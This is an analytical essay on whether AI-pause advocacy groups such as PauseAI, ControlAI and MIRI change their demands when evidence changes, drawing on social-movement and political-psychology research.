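In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members disappointed by an organization can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints time to work. But the members who care most may leave first, and the organization then loses its best critics. Hirschman also noticed that people at the extreme end of a political party have no other party to join, so they put their energy into complaining, and leaders hear a lot from them.

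A group can lose much of its volunteer labor when only a few members leave. Suppose that 900 of a group's 1,000 members give one hour a month and the other 100 give 40 hours each. If the group relaxes a demand, and the 900 welcome the change but 50 of the 100 quit over it, the group loses 5% of its members and 41% of its volunteer hours. A leader who expects this may avoid a change that almost all members would accept.

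The sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash thought that how members affect a group's goals depends on how much the group asks of them. Their article "Social Movement Organizations" (1966) contrasts inclusive organizations, which require little more than general support, with exclusive ones, which put recruits through a long trial period and expect discipline and a lot of time.

| | Inclusive membership | Exclusive membership |
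| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside pressure to change goals | More exposed | Better protected |
| After the goal is won or lost | Tends to fade away | More likely to adopt a new goal |
| Coalitions and mergers | More likely | Less likely |
| Splits | Less likely | More likely |

Zald and Ash offered these as propositions for others to test. Together, the propositions suggest that an exclusive group can change its goals but may break apart in the process. The Treatment Action Group fits the claim that such groups can change, since it was small and selective and quickly revised its demand on drug approval.

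By this standard PauseAI is inclusive, because anyone can join its online discussions and attend its meetings. It asks more of organizers. Under its 2026 charter, a new local group needs approval from its country's lead or the organizing director before it can use the federation's resources. Stop AI is closer to the exclusive type, since members who block a company's doors risk arrest.

### Experiments on party loyalty

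Most of the experimental evidence on identity and belief comes from studies of political parties. In "Party Over Policy" (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to judge a welfare program. Some read about a generous version that paid nearly $800 a month to a family with one child, and others about a strict version that paid $250. When Cohen gave no information about the parties, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one. When the students read that their own party supported the program and the other party opposed it, they tended to support it, and the size of the benefits made little difference. They denied that their party's position had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people.

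This looks bad for independent thinking, but it also suggests that a group could change its demand without losing its members. Cohen's students supported whichever level of benefits their party backed. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard found something similar outside the laboratory, in "How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World" (2021). They surveyed the same Danes five times over a period in which parties suddenly reversed their positions on two welfare issues. Supporters quickly moved toward their party's new position, even when it contradicted their previous beliefs.

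Identity may be a bigger obstacle for an ordinary member who wants a revision than for a leader who announces one. But someone who joined a pause campaign for the pause has fewer reasons to stay if the campaign drops that demand than a party supporter has after the party reverses its position on welfare.

Later experiments also suggest that Cohen's students paid unusually little attention to policy. John Bullock (2011) gave people more detail about proposed health policies and found that the detail affected their opinions at least as much as party cues did. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues with 4,531 Americans. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often had more influence than the message but did not noticeably reduce the message's effect, so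 people seemed to add the two together.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed a stronger effect called identity-protective reasoning. A person's opinion on gun control hardly affects the law, but it can lose them friends. People therefore have a reason to interpret evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group, and people who reason well may be better at this.

Kahan and colleagues tested the idea with 1,111 American adults in "Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government", which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. Some participants saw invented results for a skin cream:

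| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who did not use it. The cream can seem to work at first glance because the number of users who improved, 223, is the largest number shown. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The advantage was about 25 percentage points among the least numerate and about 45 among the most numerate.

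The finding about numerate people has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand repeated the test in a large random sample of Americans for their 2023 paper, "No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning". Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook had pointed out in 2020 that such experiments do not separate the effects of group loyalty from those of earlier beliefs. Someone who has read for years that nobody can control advanced AI should doubt a single reassuring test more than a newcomer would. If the earlier reading was sound, this caution is reasonable whether or not the person belongs to a group.

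People generally accept corrections. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people for "The Elusive Backfire Effect" (2019), and found almost no sign that a correction made anyone believe a false claim more strongly. But people can accept a correction without changing their loyalties. During the 2016 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Trump supporters corrections of statements Trump had made. The supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of Trump stayed the same.

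A campaign's members might likewise accept a new figure and keep the old demand. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US describes a small example in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, where a protest's published description contained an error. She corrected the error, called it "a very unfortunate mistake", and kept the protest's request about military work, though a critic thought she should have dropped it. Whether she was right to keep it depends on how much the request relied on the error.

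### A prophecy and its archive

Survey participants risk little by changing their minds. Elmore quit a job to campaign for a pause, and people who have given up that much may respond differently to evidence against their beliefs. For decades the standard source on such people was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter of Dorothy Martin's followers. Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers.

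The researchers and their assistants, who had joined the group under false pretenses, reported that when no flood came, the followers who had waited together kept their faith and began to seek publicity, while several who had waited alone stopped believing. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with what one knows. Winning converts would ease the discomfort, because a belief seems more credible when other people share it.

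Thomas Kelly examined newly opened archives for "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'" (2025) and concluded that the book's central story was false and that its researchers had known this. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts well before December. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered with events. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and members of the team invented psychic messages.

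Martin continued to work as a medium for decades under the name Sister Thedra, so she gave up the prediction without giving up the beliefs behind it. An independent test by Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden in 1962 had already cast doubt on the idea that a failed prediction makes believers more zealous. They followed an American church group in which more than 100 members had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. The members came out still believing but did not try to convert anyone.

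The Martin case therefore cannot support the common claim that believers become more determined when proved wrong. People can find ways to keep a belief after a failed prediction, as the church members did, but a committed group can also break up. AI campaigns have rarely faced such a clear test, because PauseAI has not named a date by which superintelligence will cause a disaster.

### When the name contains the demand

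PauseAI and Stop AI are both named after their demands, which affects who joins. A person who wants stricter safety tests but no pause is unlikely to join PauseAI, so few of its members would welcome a switch to that demand.

PauseAI UK would also lose a lot by changing its name. It considers its name recognition and high search ranking crucial, since people who become worried about AI find the group on their own. It admits that it often has short-term reasons to water down its message, and is glad that its name commits it to a strong position.

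Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, gave a related reason for organizing around a pause when answering comments on the group's fundraising appeal, arguing that a precise demand makes it harder for other political actors to capture the movement. One reader had worried that AI companies might set up a regulatory body that restricted their rivals and exempted their own work as "safety research". The word "pause" offers limited protection against this, because a government could call that arrangement a pause. Members would need to know the details of the demand to see the difference.

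A name that makes it hard for an organization to give in to pressure also makes it hard to act on new evidence. The American group Zero Population Growth, founded in 1968, urged couples to have no more than two children. By 1972 the US birth rate had fallen below replacement level, the rate at which the population would eventually stop growing without immigration. The group kept its name until 2002, when it became Population Connection. It could defend the delay because the American population was still growing, but couples had long been having few enough children to meet the aim in its name.

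"Pause" is more flexible than "stop". It implies that development could resume, so PauseAI can set a condition for ending the pause without contradicting itself. The word also doesn't specify a threshold. The group could raise its compute limit a hundredfold and still be asking for a pause, but it could not easily switch to asking for licensing.

Names that express a goal or an identity leave a group more room to change its demands. Humans in Control, Gates's grassroots group, wants an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. If it decided that another policy would keep humans in control, it would not need a new name. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a pledge promoted by online video creators, and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver it to lawmakers. People who sign it ask for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and join "Team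 Human". Even an expert-led group can recruit people through a shared identity, but the "Team Human" identity does not depend on a particular policy.

PauseAI US has another reason to keep demanding a treaty to pause AI. It writes on a donation page that most of its benefit will probably come from making moderate measures politically easier, even if governments never agree to a treaty. If so, new evidence that a treaty is unlikely gives the group little reason to change its demand. Evidence that a pause would do harm would still matter, because the group also presents the treaty as the best solution.

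### One demand, many reasons

Elmore describes PauseAI as a coalition. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising post from the end of 2025, Elmore wrote that it "is not an ideology" and welcomes everyone who thinks a pause would be good. Members of PauseAI US include people afraid of extinction, artists angry about copyright, and actors who want to protect their digital likenesses. The international group lists "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires" among its values.

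Members' motives may be more mixed than the group's leaders would like. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks and grievances. This is one organizer's impression of a small national group, but the London march of February 2026 had a similar balance. PauseAI UK organized it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already causes. About 300 people, split equally between the two groups, walked past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross. PauseAI UK called it the largest protest yet devoted entirely to AI's risks.

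A mixed membership might make the demand easier to change, since people with different worries have less of a shared worldview to defend. They also bring useful experience. At a meeting of PauseAI's national groups, someone proposed ethical investment guidelines based on how much companies contribute to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could use such guidelines to look responsible without changing much, and gave examples from environmental marketing.

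But members who want a pause for different reasons can make the demand less responsive to evidence. Suppose half of a group fears extinction and the rest fear unemployment or theft of their creative work. If researchers proved that they could control superintelligent AI, only the first half would lose their reason for wanting a pause. The others could keep the demand in place even though the group had lost its most important argument. The demand holds such a coalition together, so it is harder to treat as just a means to an end.

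Members who dislike AI for many reasons could also pull the group toward opposing it altogether. PauseAI's national groups handle this risk differently. The Australian director tries to bring conversations with politicians back to extinction, including when people raise data centers. PauseAI UK presents the risks as a single spectrum and uses job losses to introduce the larger danger. The British approach probably attracts more people, but some of them may never become concerned about that larger danger.

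PauseAI's published demands do not yet show such a pull. The British group added campaigns for an AI liability law and for changes to a cybersecurity bill, but its main goal was still a global pause. The March charter says PauseAI is "not anti-technology". Under the group's values, members may use AI and should avoid "purity spirals", in which they compete to be the strictest. If members were turning against AI in general, they would probably attack those passages first. But FLI's Pro-Human declaration, which took on the concerns of new allies, is a reason for caution.

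### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI told its supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The two organizations were legally separate, but many people thought of them as one. In February, a version of PauseAI's website had still listed Elmore among its national chapter leaders.

In *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile, Elmore describes a treaty to pause frontier development until there is "representative oversight" and further work can be done safely. These terms closely match PauseAI's condition for ending a pause.

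PauseAI's stated objection was to conduct. It wrote that it endorses pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It added that the movement would not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". After attacks on Sam Altman and his home that spring, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* had also called the attacks morally wrong and asked supporters to be respectful and act in good faith.

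Elmore disagrees about what the movement needs. "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them," she had written, adding that there was no right way to deliver such a criticism. According to one reader's summary, she argues that AI is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, and that public callouts bring in donations and recruits. She has said that her posts represent the outlook of PauseAI US, so the international group could hardly treat them as private opinions.

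Punishment was the part of the dispute closest to a policy disagreement. In a blog post, Elmore had imagined a near-disaster that persuaded the world to pause, followed by trials of AI developers like those of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. Some critics read this as a threat, while defenders replied that a fair trial is the alternative to violence. Neither group's summary of its demand mentions trials, and PauseAI based its case on attacks on character. So the break was about conduct, though some observers suspected that PauseAI also wanted to reassure funders.

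The two groups also have different ideas about why people should join. PauseAI wants members to feel at home, while Elmore wants people to come because they believe in the work, "not bc I was nice to them". In Clark and Wilson's terms, PauseAI relies more on solidary rewards and Elmore more on purposive ones.

PauseAI UK and PauseAI US probably also attract different people because they behave differently. One member of the public had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought it endorsed Elmore's approach. One of Elmore's supporters said a harsh tone attracts people who are tired of polite debate. If the groups keep attracting different people, PauseAI US may find it harder to relax its demand, because its members would have to reconcile with people they have publicly condemned.

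The protest movement has split over conduct before. Elmore says she removed the founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to do illegal things and disruptive stunts. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Stop AI then removed two founders in 2025 in a dispute over nonviolence. As with ACT UP in 1992, people who made the same demand could not agree on how to press it. None of these splits began with a change of demand, so they don't show whether members would accept one.

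### Researchers and effective altruists have identities too

Identities other than membership of a protest group might also affect how people in AI safety judge evidence. Many researchers and funders belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and some campaigners started there too. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* notes that both Elmore and Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK have backgrounds in EA and AI safety.

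Elmore, who helped lead effective altruism groups for a decade, thinks effective altruists are the ones protecting their conclusions. In her account, they gain friends, status and jobs by staying close to AI companies, and many trained for technical research that a campaign against those companies might make awkward. She says leaving the community meant losing "kind of my extended family". She also complains that effective altruists refused to come to her protests, then cited the low turnout as evidence that a pause was a poor strategy.

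She is not a neutral source. When a reader suggested that she was not open to being convinced by effective altruists either, she replied, "You're right, I'm not," and said she already knew their arguments. But someone who has stopped listening to one community may still respond to new evidence about AI. Another reader pointed out that EA opinion was more mixed than she implied, since PauseAI US had ranked very well in an EA Forum vote on which charities should receive donations.

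Concern for their reputation can also keep experts from supporting a demand. Fournes says that people like the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. In an online discussion, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, an anonymous commenter called policy "a team sport" and described PauseAI as dead weight. One comment is weak evidence about a profession, but it shows that a critic of a protest group can also think in terms of teams.

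Better evidence comes from the life sciences. In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders seem to have stayed away while the scientist was alive, even though the field had journals, experiments and strong norms favoring evidence.

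Professional training can reduce the influence of identity on judgment in the area it covers. Kahan and colleagues (2016) gave legal problems with politically charged details to 253 American judges, and to lawyers, law students and members of the public. The public's answers followed their cultural outlook, but the judges largely agreed with one another whatever their politics. On general questions, such as the risks of climate change, the judges were as divided as everyone else. AI safety researchers may have a similar advantage when they assess an experiment on a model. Their training helps them less in deciding whether governments should pause AI development, because nobody has had much practice at making such decisions.

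## Do expert-led groups revise more readily than mass movements?

Professional training seems to help people judge evidence in their own field, so groups run by researchers and policy specialists might revise their demands more readily than groups that organize protests. A dozen employees can also agree on a new position in a week, whereas PauseAI would have to explain one to thousands of supporters in more than 15 countries. Expert-led groups do much of their work in private briefings, where they can qualify or drop a claim without a public announcement. They also have a reason to correct their mistakes, because officials tend to stop inviting advisers whose facts turn out to be wrong.

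Mobilizing groups gain less from getting the details right. Da Rui and Fournes point out that legislators judge constituents' letters mostly by how many arrive and how committed the writers seem. In their view, professional briefers make the detailed case, while volunteers show that voters care. A mobilizing group that passes every correction on to its volunteers therefore risks muddling its message for little benefit.

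Expert-led groups depend on access to officials and a reputation for being reasonable, so they may weaken a demand to what officials will accept. They would then revise their demands often, but in response to politics rather than evidence.

### Trimming a demand to fit the audience

Connor Leahy, who now leads ControlAI's American work, wrote with Gabe in 2023 that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress toward human-level AI should stop. These people considered a stop infeasible and feared losing influence over smaller measures if they asked for one, so they publicly supported only the smaller measures. Leahy and Gabe called this lying. One reader objected that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference.

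When a group publicly asks for less than it wants, it is hard to tell whether the group responds to evidence. Suppose a group privately wants a halt but publicly asks for safety tests because officials will listen to that request. New findings could double its estimate of the danger without changing its demand. If officials later became more receptive, it might ask for a halt even though it had learned nothing more about AI.

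Narrowing a demand doesn't always get it enacted. California's SB 1047 applied only to very large or costly models and mostly required safety plans, audits and whistleblower protections. AI companies still fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

ControlAI thinks the advice to trim its demands was mistaken. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the person who devised the group's lobbying plan, says experts warned against raising extinction or binding regulation with politicians. By early 2026, the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. The experts had evidently misjudged what lawmakers would sign, though signing takes little effort. A critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, looked up five of them, and found that just one had spoken about superintelligence.

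### Leaders who protect the organization

The sociologist Robert Michels gave a more general reason to doubt that leaders always do what their cause requires. In *Political Parties* (1911), he asked why socialist parties that preached democracy had such powerful leaders, using the German Social Democrats as his main example. He argued that a large party cannot decide everything in meetings, so it hires officials. These officials acquire skills that members lack and control the party's newspapers, funds and agenda, while most members have little time for politics and are glad to leave it to them. In time the officials come to depend on the party for their income and status, so they avoid anything that might endanger the party, even when taking the risk would serve its aims.

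Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy and expected it to make radical parties cautious. In August 1914 the Social Democrats in parliament voted to fund Germany's war, partly because their leaders feared the government would otherwise suppress the party.

Whether an advocacy group's leaders lean toward relaxing a demand or keeping it probably depends on what the group needs to survive. Regardless of the evidence, leaders of an expert-led group have a reason to relax a demand to protect their access to policymakers, while leaders of a mass movement have a reason to keep it to protect their volunteer base and well-known name.

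PauseAI has recently become more like the organizations Michels described. A leadership team of about 20 people used to set its direction. Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has replaced that team with a small professional executive, which is overseen by a board and advised by a council of volunteers. The new structure should make it easier to agree on a revision, but the executives are now paid to run an organization built around a pause.

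Michels's law has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union whose two internal parties regularly voted each other out of office. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman (2000) studied local unions in California that had given up routine services for aggressive organizing. These locals had usually been through a crisis, hired staff with experience in other movements, and come under pressure from their national union. In both studies, organizations changed partly because different people took charge, which does not show that established leaders changed their minds.

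### The case for one fixed demand

PauseAI describes the pause it calls for as a means to an end, but says a movement needs one clear demand. The three main arguments for a single clear demand concern coordination, bargaining and co-optation.

The coordination argument is that people who have never met need to ask for the same thing. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that politicians notice a movement when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A large crowd making a dozen different requests lacks unity. Some demands are also easier to rally around than others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. A pause is a similarly obvious choice, unlike a particular licensing scheme.

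This is a good reason to have one demand at a time, but it justifies keeping the same demand for years only if switching is very disruptive. PauseAI's practice suggests that volunteers tolerate a fair amount of variation in the details behind the slogan. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to an international pause: a treaty, and a "unilateral supply-chain pause", in which a single company the industry cannot do without, such as the chip designer Nvidia or the chipmaker TSMC, stops its work. Yet da Rui and Fournes write that the group never asks for a unilateral pause. The movement has coped with this inconsistency, presumably because most people joined to support a pause rather than a particular way of achieving it.

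Schelling also argued that a negotiator who cannot back down may get a better offer, because the other side knows that a poor one will fail. If ministers expect PauseAI to settle for voluntary safety tests, they will offer only those. But refusing to back down works only for a group that has something to withhold, such as votes, and da Rui and Fournes admit that politicians do not yet face a bloc of voters who care about extinction.

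A movement that refuses to compromise can also lose what it has won. The Anti-Saloon League, which helped win Prohibition in the United States, spent the 1920s opposing the legalization of light beer and wine. Some opponents of Prohibition who might have accepted that compromise joined the campaign for full repeal, which succeeded in 1933. The Depression probably did more to end Prohibition, because it made the jobs and taxes from alcohol attractive, but the League's refusal left lawmakers no middle position.

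When a campaign revises its demands because of new evidence, its opponents may mistake this for yielding to pressure and conclude that more pressure will work. TAG reduced this problem in the saquinavir dispute by stating beforehand what would satisfy it.

### Can someone else redirect the movement?

The third argument is that a fixed demand makes a movement harder to co-opt, because members can compare what politicians deliver with what the movement asked for. This protection is limited. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze had a clear demand, but politicians could still endorse it and carry on as before. The campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and about a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution that amendments had weakened. Later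 that month it voted to fund a new missile, the MX, and dozens of members supported both measures.

A reader commenting on PauseAI's fundraising appeal worried that AI companies would exempt their own research. This was part of a broader objection from a private chat, which was that campaigners are gathering political will but are not very skilled at politics, and more skilled people will take it over. The campaigners may think they are working toward a treaty when they are working toward whatever those people want. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads and which the railroads arguably used to suppress competition. On this view, anyone without a plan to prevent such a takeover should perhaps not build the movement at all.

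Historians disagree about the railroads. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad executives had wanted federal control to limit competition. Albro Martin, in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), blamed the commission for holding rates so low that the railroads could not invest. If Martin is right, the commission hurt the industry for at least part of its history.

PauseAI replied that the danger is real and that a movement has to show it can withstand it. It proposed several safeguards:

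- a "tamper-evident" demand, with good policy drafting by allied groups behind it
- power shared between the center and the local groups, so that nobody can capture the movement by winning over a few people
- members who expect AI companies to try to persuade them that the problem is solved
- independence from political parties

A PauseAI volunteer in Australia added that concern about AI is growing anyway and that somebody will direct it. This is the best part of the reply, because if PauseAI closed, voters would still be frightened and would have one fewer organization to explain what a treaty should contain. Another participant thought that even a captured regulator might slow the race between companies. The reader who had raised the objection answered that such a regulator might also entrench the largest companies, but still favored campaigning for a halt.

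A campaign needs a more detailed demand than "pause" if people are to notice when it has been weakened, and that detail is hard to supply. PauseAI does not usually write policy, so it would rely on expert-led groups for the details, and those groups may want to keep officials happy. Details also go out of date, so a campaign that wants protection from co-optation has to keep revising its thresholds and definitions, even if its slogan stays the same.

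### MIRI's turn from research to a halt

MIRI has changed course more often than most advocacy groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it then built a community of people worried about risks from AI, began mathematical research in 2013, and started a more engineering-heavy program in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the 2017 program had "largely failed".

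In 2023 MIRI made policy its main objective. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them from reckless or malicious users. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

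MIRI gave two reasons. It had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It also had more hope for politics. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had asked participants at a Senate forum how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

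By the four-part test, this is partly an evidence-driven revision. The failed research and the new models came before the change, and MIRI cited both. The demand also fits the evidence, since people who expect to run out of time will ask for more time. Money is an unlikely cause, since MIRI (2024) reported at the end of 2024 that it had reserves for about two years, though it was uncertain what would follow. New leadership probably explains little. MIRI announced Malo Bourgon as chief executive in October 2023, the year the strategy changed, but he had already been its chief operating officer.

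Political opportunity is harder to rule out as an explanation, because MIRI itself cites it. Senators' interest in extinction is not information about capabilities, risks or a policy's effects. Yudkowsky had already called the situation "incredibly grim" in late 2021, but MIRI did not campaign for a treaty then. MIRI seems to have chosen its demand because of the evidence about alignment and made it in 2023 because of the political opening.

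Several readers doubted that the evidence was strong enough. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their lack of success showed little about how hard the problem was. Another recalled telling MIRI in 2011 that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and thought it was now probably overconfident about the difficulty. If so, MIRI had responded to evidence but had overreacted to its own failures. The announcement also included a note from a staff member who disagreed and wanted MIRI to keep its focus on research, especially work that would help governments set safety standards.

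MIRI did identify the claim its demand rested on. In the discussion, one of its staff wrote that without the premise that researchers would not solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". But the institute later offered an argument that needs less pessimism. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), it asks how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction is "only" 10%. This may persuade officials who think MIRI is too gloomy. It also makes the demand less sensitive to good news, because MIRI could still argue for the treaty if research cut its own estimate to 10%.

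### ControlAI's successive campaigns

ControlAI has made more demands than MIRI in a much shorter time. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's formation to October 2023, just before the British AI safety summit. ControlAI first targeted responsible scaling policies, the rules AI companies write for themselves about which safeguards they will add as their models grow stronger.

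| Period | Main demand |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2023 | Governments at the summit should not endorse responsible scaling policies |
| November to December 2023 | The European Union should not exempt the most powerful general models from its AI Act |
| December 2023 to June 2024 | Governments should ban deepfakes, including the making of tools that produce them |
| From late 2024 | Britain should pass binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems |
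| From March 2025 | Countries should ban superintelligence, restrict AI abilities that could lead to it, and license advanced AI |
| 2026 | Parliament should pass a bill that bans superintelligence and starts work on an international agreement |

ControlAI's leaders had feared extinction from the start, so growing danger does not seem to explain the group's move from deepfakes to superintelligence. Miotti, its founder, has listed the group's public warnings, beginning with Leahy's address to the House of Lords in September 2023. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* attributes the move to funding, an influence on demands that few groups admit so frankly. ControlAI ran short campaigns on several subjects "to get things going funding-wise", and later raised enough money to concentrate on superintelligence.

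One critic thought the deepfake campaign had exaggerated the harm and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. The plan's author denied that the campaign was misleading. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators supported the proposed ban, so the campaign had not obviously failed when it ended in June 2024. The group also cited no finding that deepfakes had become less harmful.

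The change in 2025 had more evidence behind it, though of a different kind. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reports that more than 20 parliamentarians, over a third of those the group had briefed, supported a pilot campaign within three months. This showed that direct briefings worked as a tactic, but not that AI had become more dangerous or that a ban would reduce the danger, so the new demand fails the test.

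ControlAI used a milder request to attract support. Its *Campaign Statement* asks Britain to keep a promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a request that does not mention a ban. More than 125 British lawmakers had signed by August 2026. The group also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (Out-Law News) explains that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill, and *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of both houses had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The ban had fewer supporters than the milder statement, but the group had also had much longer to collect signatures for the statement.

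The government said a ban was not the right approach. ControlAI did not go back to asking for regulation, as a group that trims its demands to keep officials happy might have done. Just over a week later, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

Part of the explanation may be that ControlAI doesn't depend on friendships with the officials it briefs. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticizes plans that try to place trusted people in AI companies and governments, because influential posts are scarce and allies end up competing for them. Miotti says the staff who began ControlAI's work with lawmakers had no insider networks. An expert-led group whose employees hoped for government jobs would have more reason to soften its demand.

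MIRI and ControlAI both moved toward stronger demands. MIRI went from doing research to calling for an international halt, and ControlAI went from opposing particular loopholes to seeking a worldwide ban. Miotti has also published stopgap measures against immediate security threats, but these accompany the ban rather than replace it. AI systems became much more capable during these years, so stronger demands may have been reasonable. These changes don't show whether either group would ask for less if the evidence became reassuring.

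### Dividing the work

Da Rui and Fournes suggest that one group need not do everything. They draw on the activist Bill Moyer, who thought durable movements need four kinds of participant. Citizens make a concern respectable, change agents organize them, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda. PauseAI considers itself a change agent and puts ControlAI and MIRI among the reformers. On this view, PauseAI can keep a simple demand while reformers revise the details.

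Lawmakers and the public may need different arguments. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that talk of extinction has worked on British lawmakers, but argues that it does not build public pressure. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. A drop that large may partly reflect changes in the survey. If the drop is real, groups that mobilize the public have a reason to change their supporting argument, though not necessarily their demand.

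Groups might also help each other through what sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group changes how people see a moderate one. In "Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions" (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this with 2,772 participants in two online experiments, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and another group in the same movement, whose aims and tactics varied.

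In the experiments, when another group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims did not have this effect. PauseAI US hopes that demanding a pause will make smaller measures politically easier, but the experiments suggest that a peaceful group with an ambitious demand would not do much to make ControlAI or a licensing bill look moderate. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the radical tactics tested, but Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests tend to reduce support for the movement behind them.

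In a later study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The result agrees with the experiments, but other events that month could have contributed.

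Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined large nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 and found that armed groups fighting alongside them did not, on average, make success more likely and seemed to reduce participation. AI groups have reason to worry about this because outsiders may not tell them apart. After an attack on Sam Altman in 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the suspect had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but some suspicion was bound to fall on it.

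These studies measured support for organizations. None examined whether moderate groups keep their demands up to date, or whether governments adopt better policies because a movement has several wings.

### How a whole field can change

A field of groups can respond to evidence even if no group in it changes. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in "The Population Ecology of Organizations" (1977) that organizations find it hard to change their basic features, so populations of organizations change largely because some kinds start up or grow while others shrink or close. In a 1984 article, they counted an organization's stated goals among the features most dangerous to change.

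Suppose that several pause groups receive $6 million a year in total and several licensing groups receive $4 million. Researchers then find good evidence that licensing would be enough. Every group keeps its demand, so none has to admit a mistake, but donors cut the pause groups' income by 30% a year and raise the licensing groups' income by 30% a year. After three years, the pause groups receive about $2.1 million a year and the licensing groups about $8.8 million. The pause groups' share of the money has fallen from 60% to 19%.

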